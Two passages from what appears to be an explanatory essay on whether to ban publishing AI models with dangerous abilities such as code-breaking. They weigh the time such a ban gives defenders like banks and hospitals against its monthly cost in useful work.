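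Cryptography is a good example, because replacing a weak encryption scheme takes a long time but largely solves the problem. Hashim and colleagues report that the US National Security Agency has urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each month that attackers lack a code-breaking model gives banks and hospitals more time to replace their systems. Defenders would progress faster if they could use such a model themselves, through the kind of restricted hosted access some companies already offer. MiniMax's scheme covers only Chinese institutions, so a hospital in Brazil would have to wait for help from someone else.

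The calculation also depends on a probability nobody can measure. With these numbers, the ban is worthwhile if the monthly chance of disaster is above 1 in 200,000, and experts' estimates of such risks can easily differ by more than that. The length of the delay is easier to check, because a regulator can test the best model that people can already download. If that model has the same dangerous ability, a ban on publishing another one gains no time and still costs £50 million a month in useful work.
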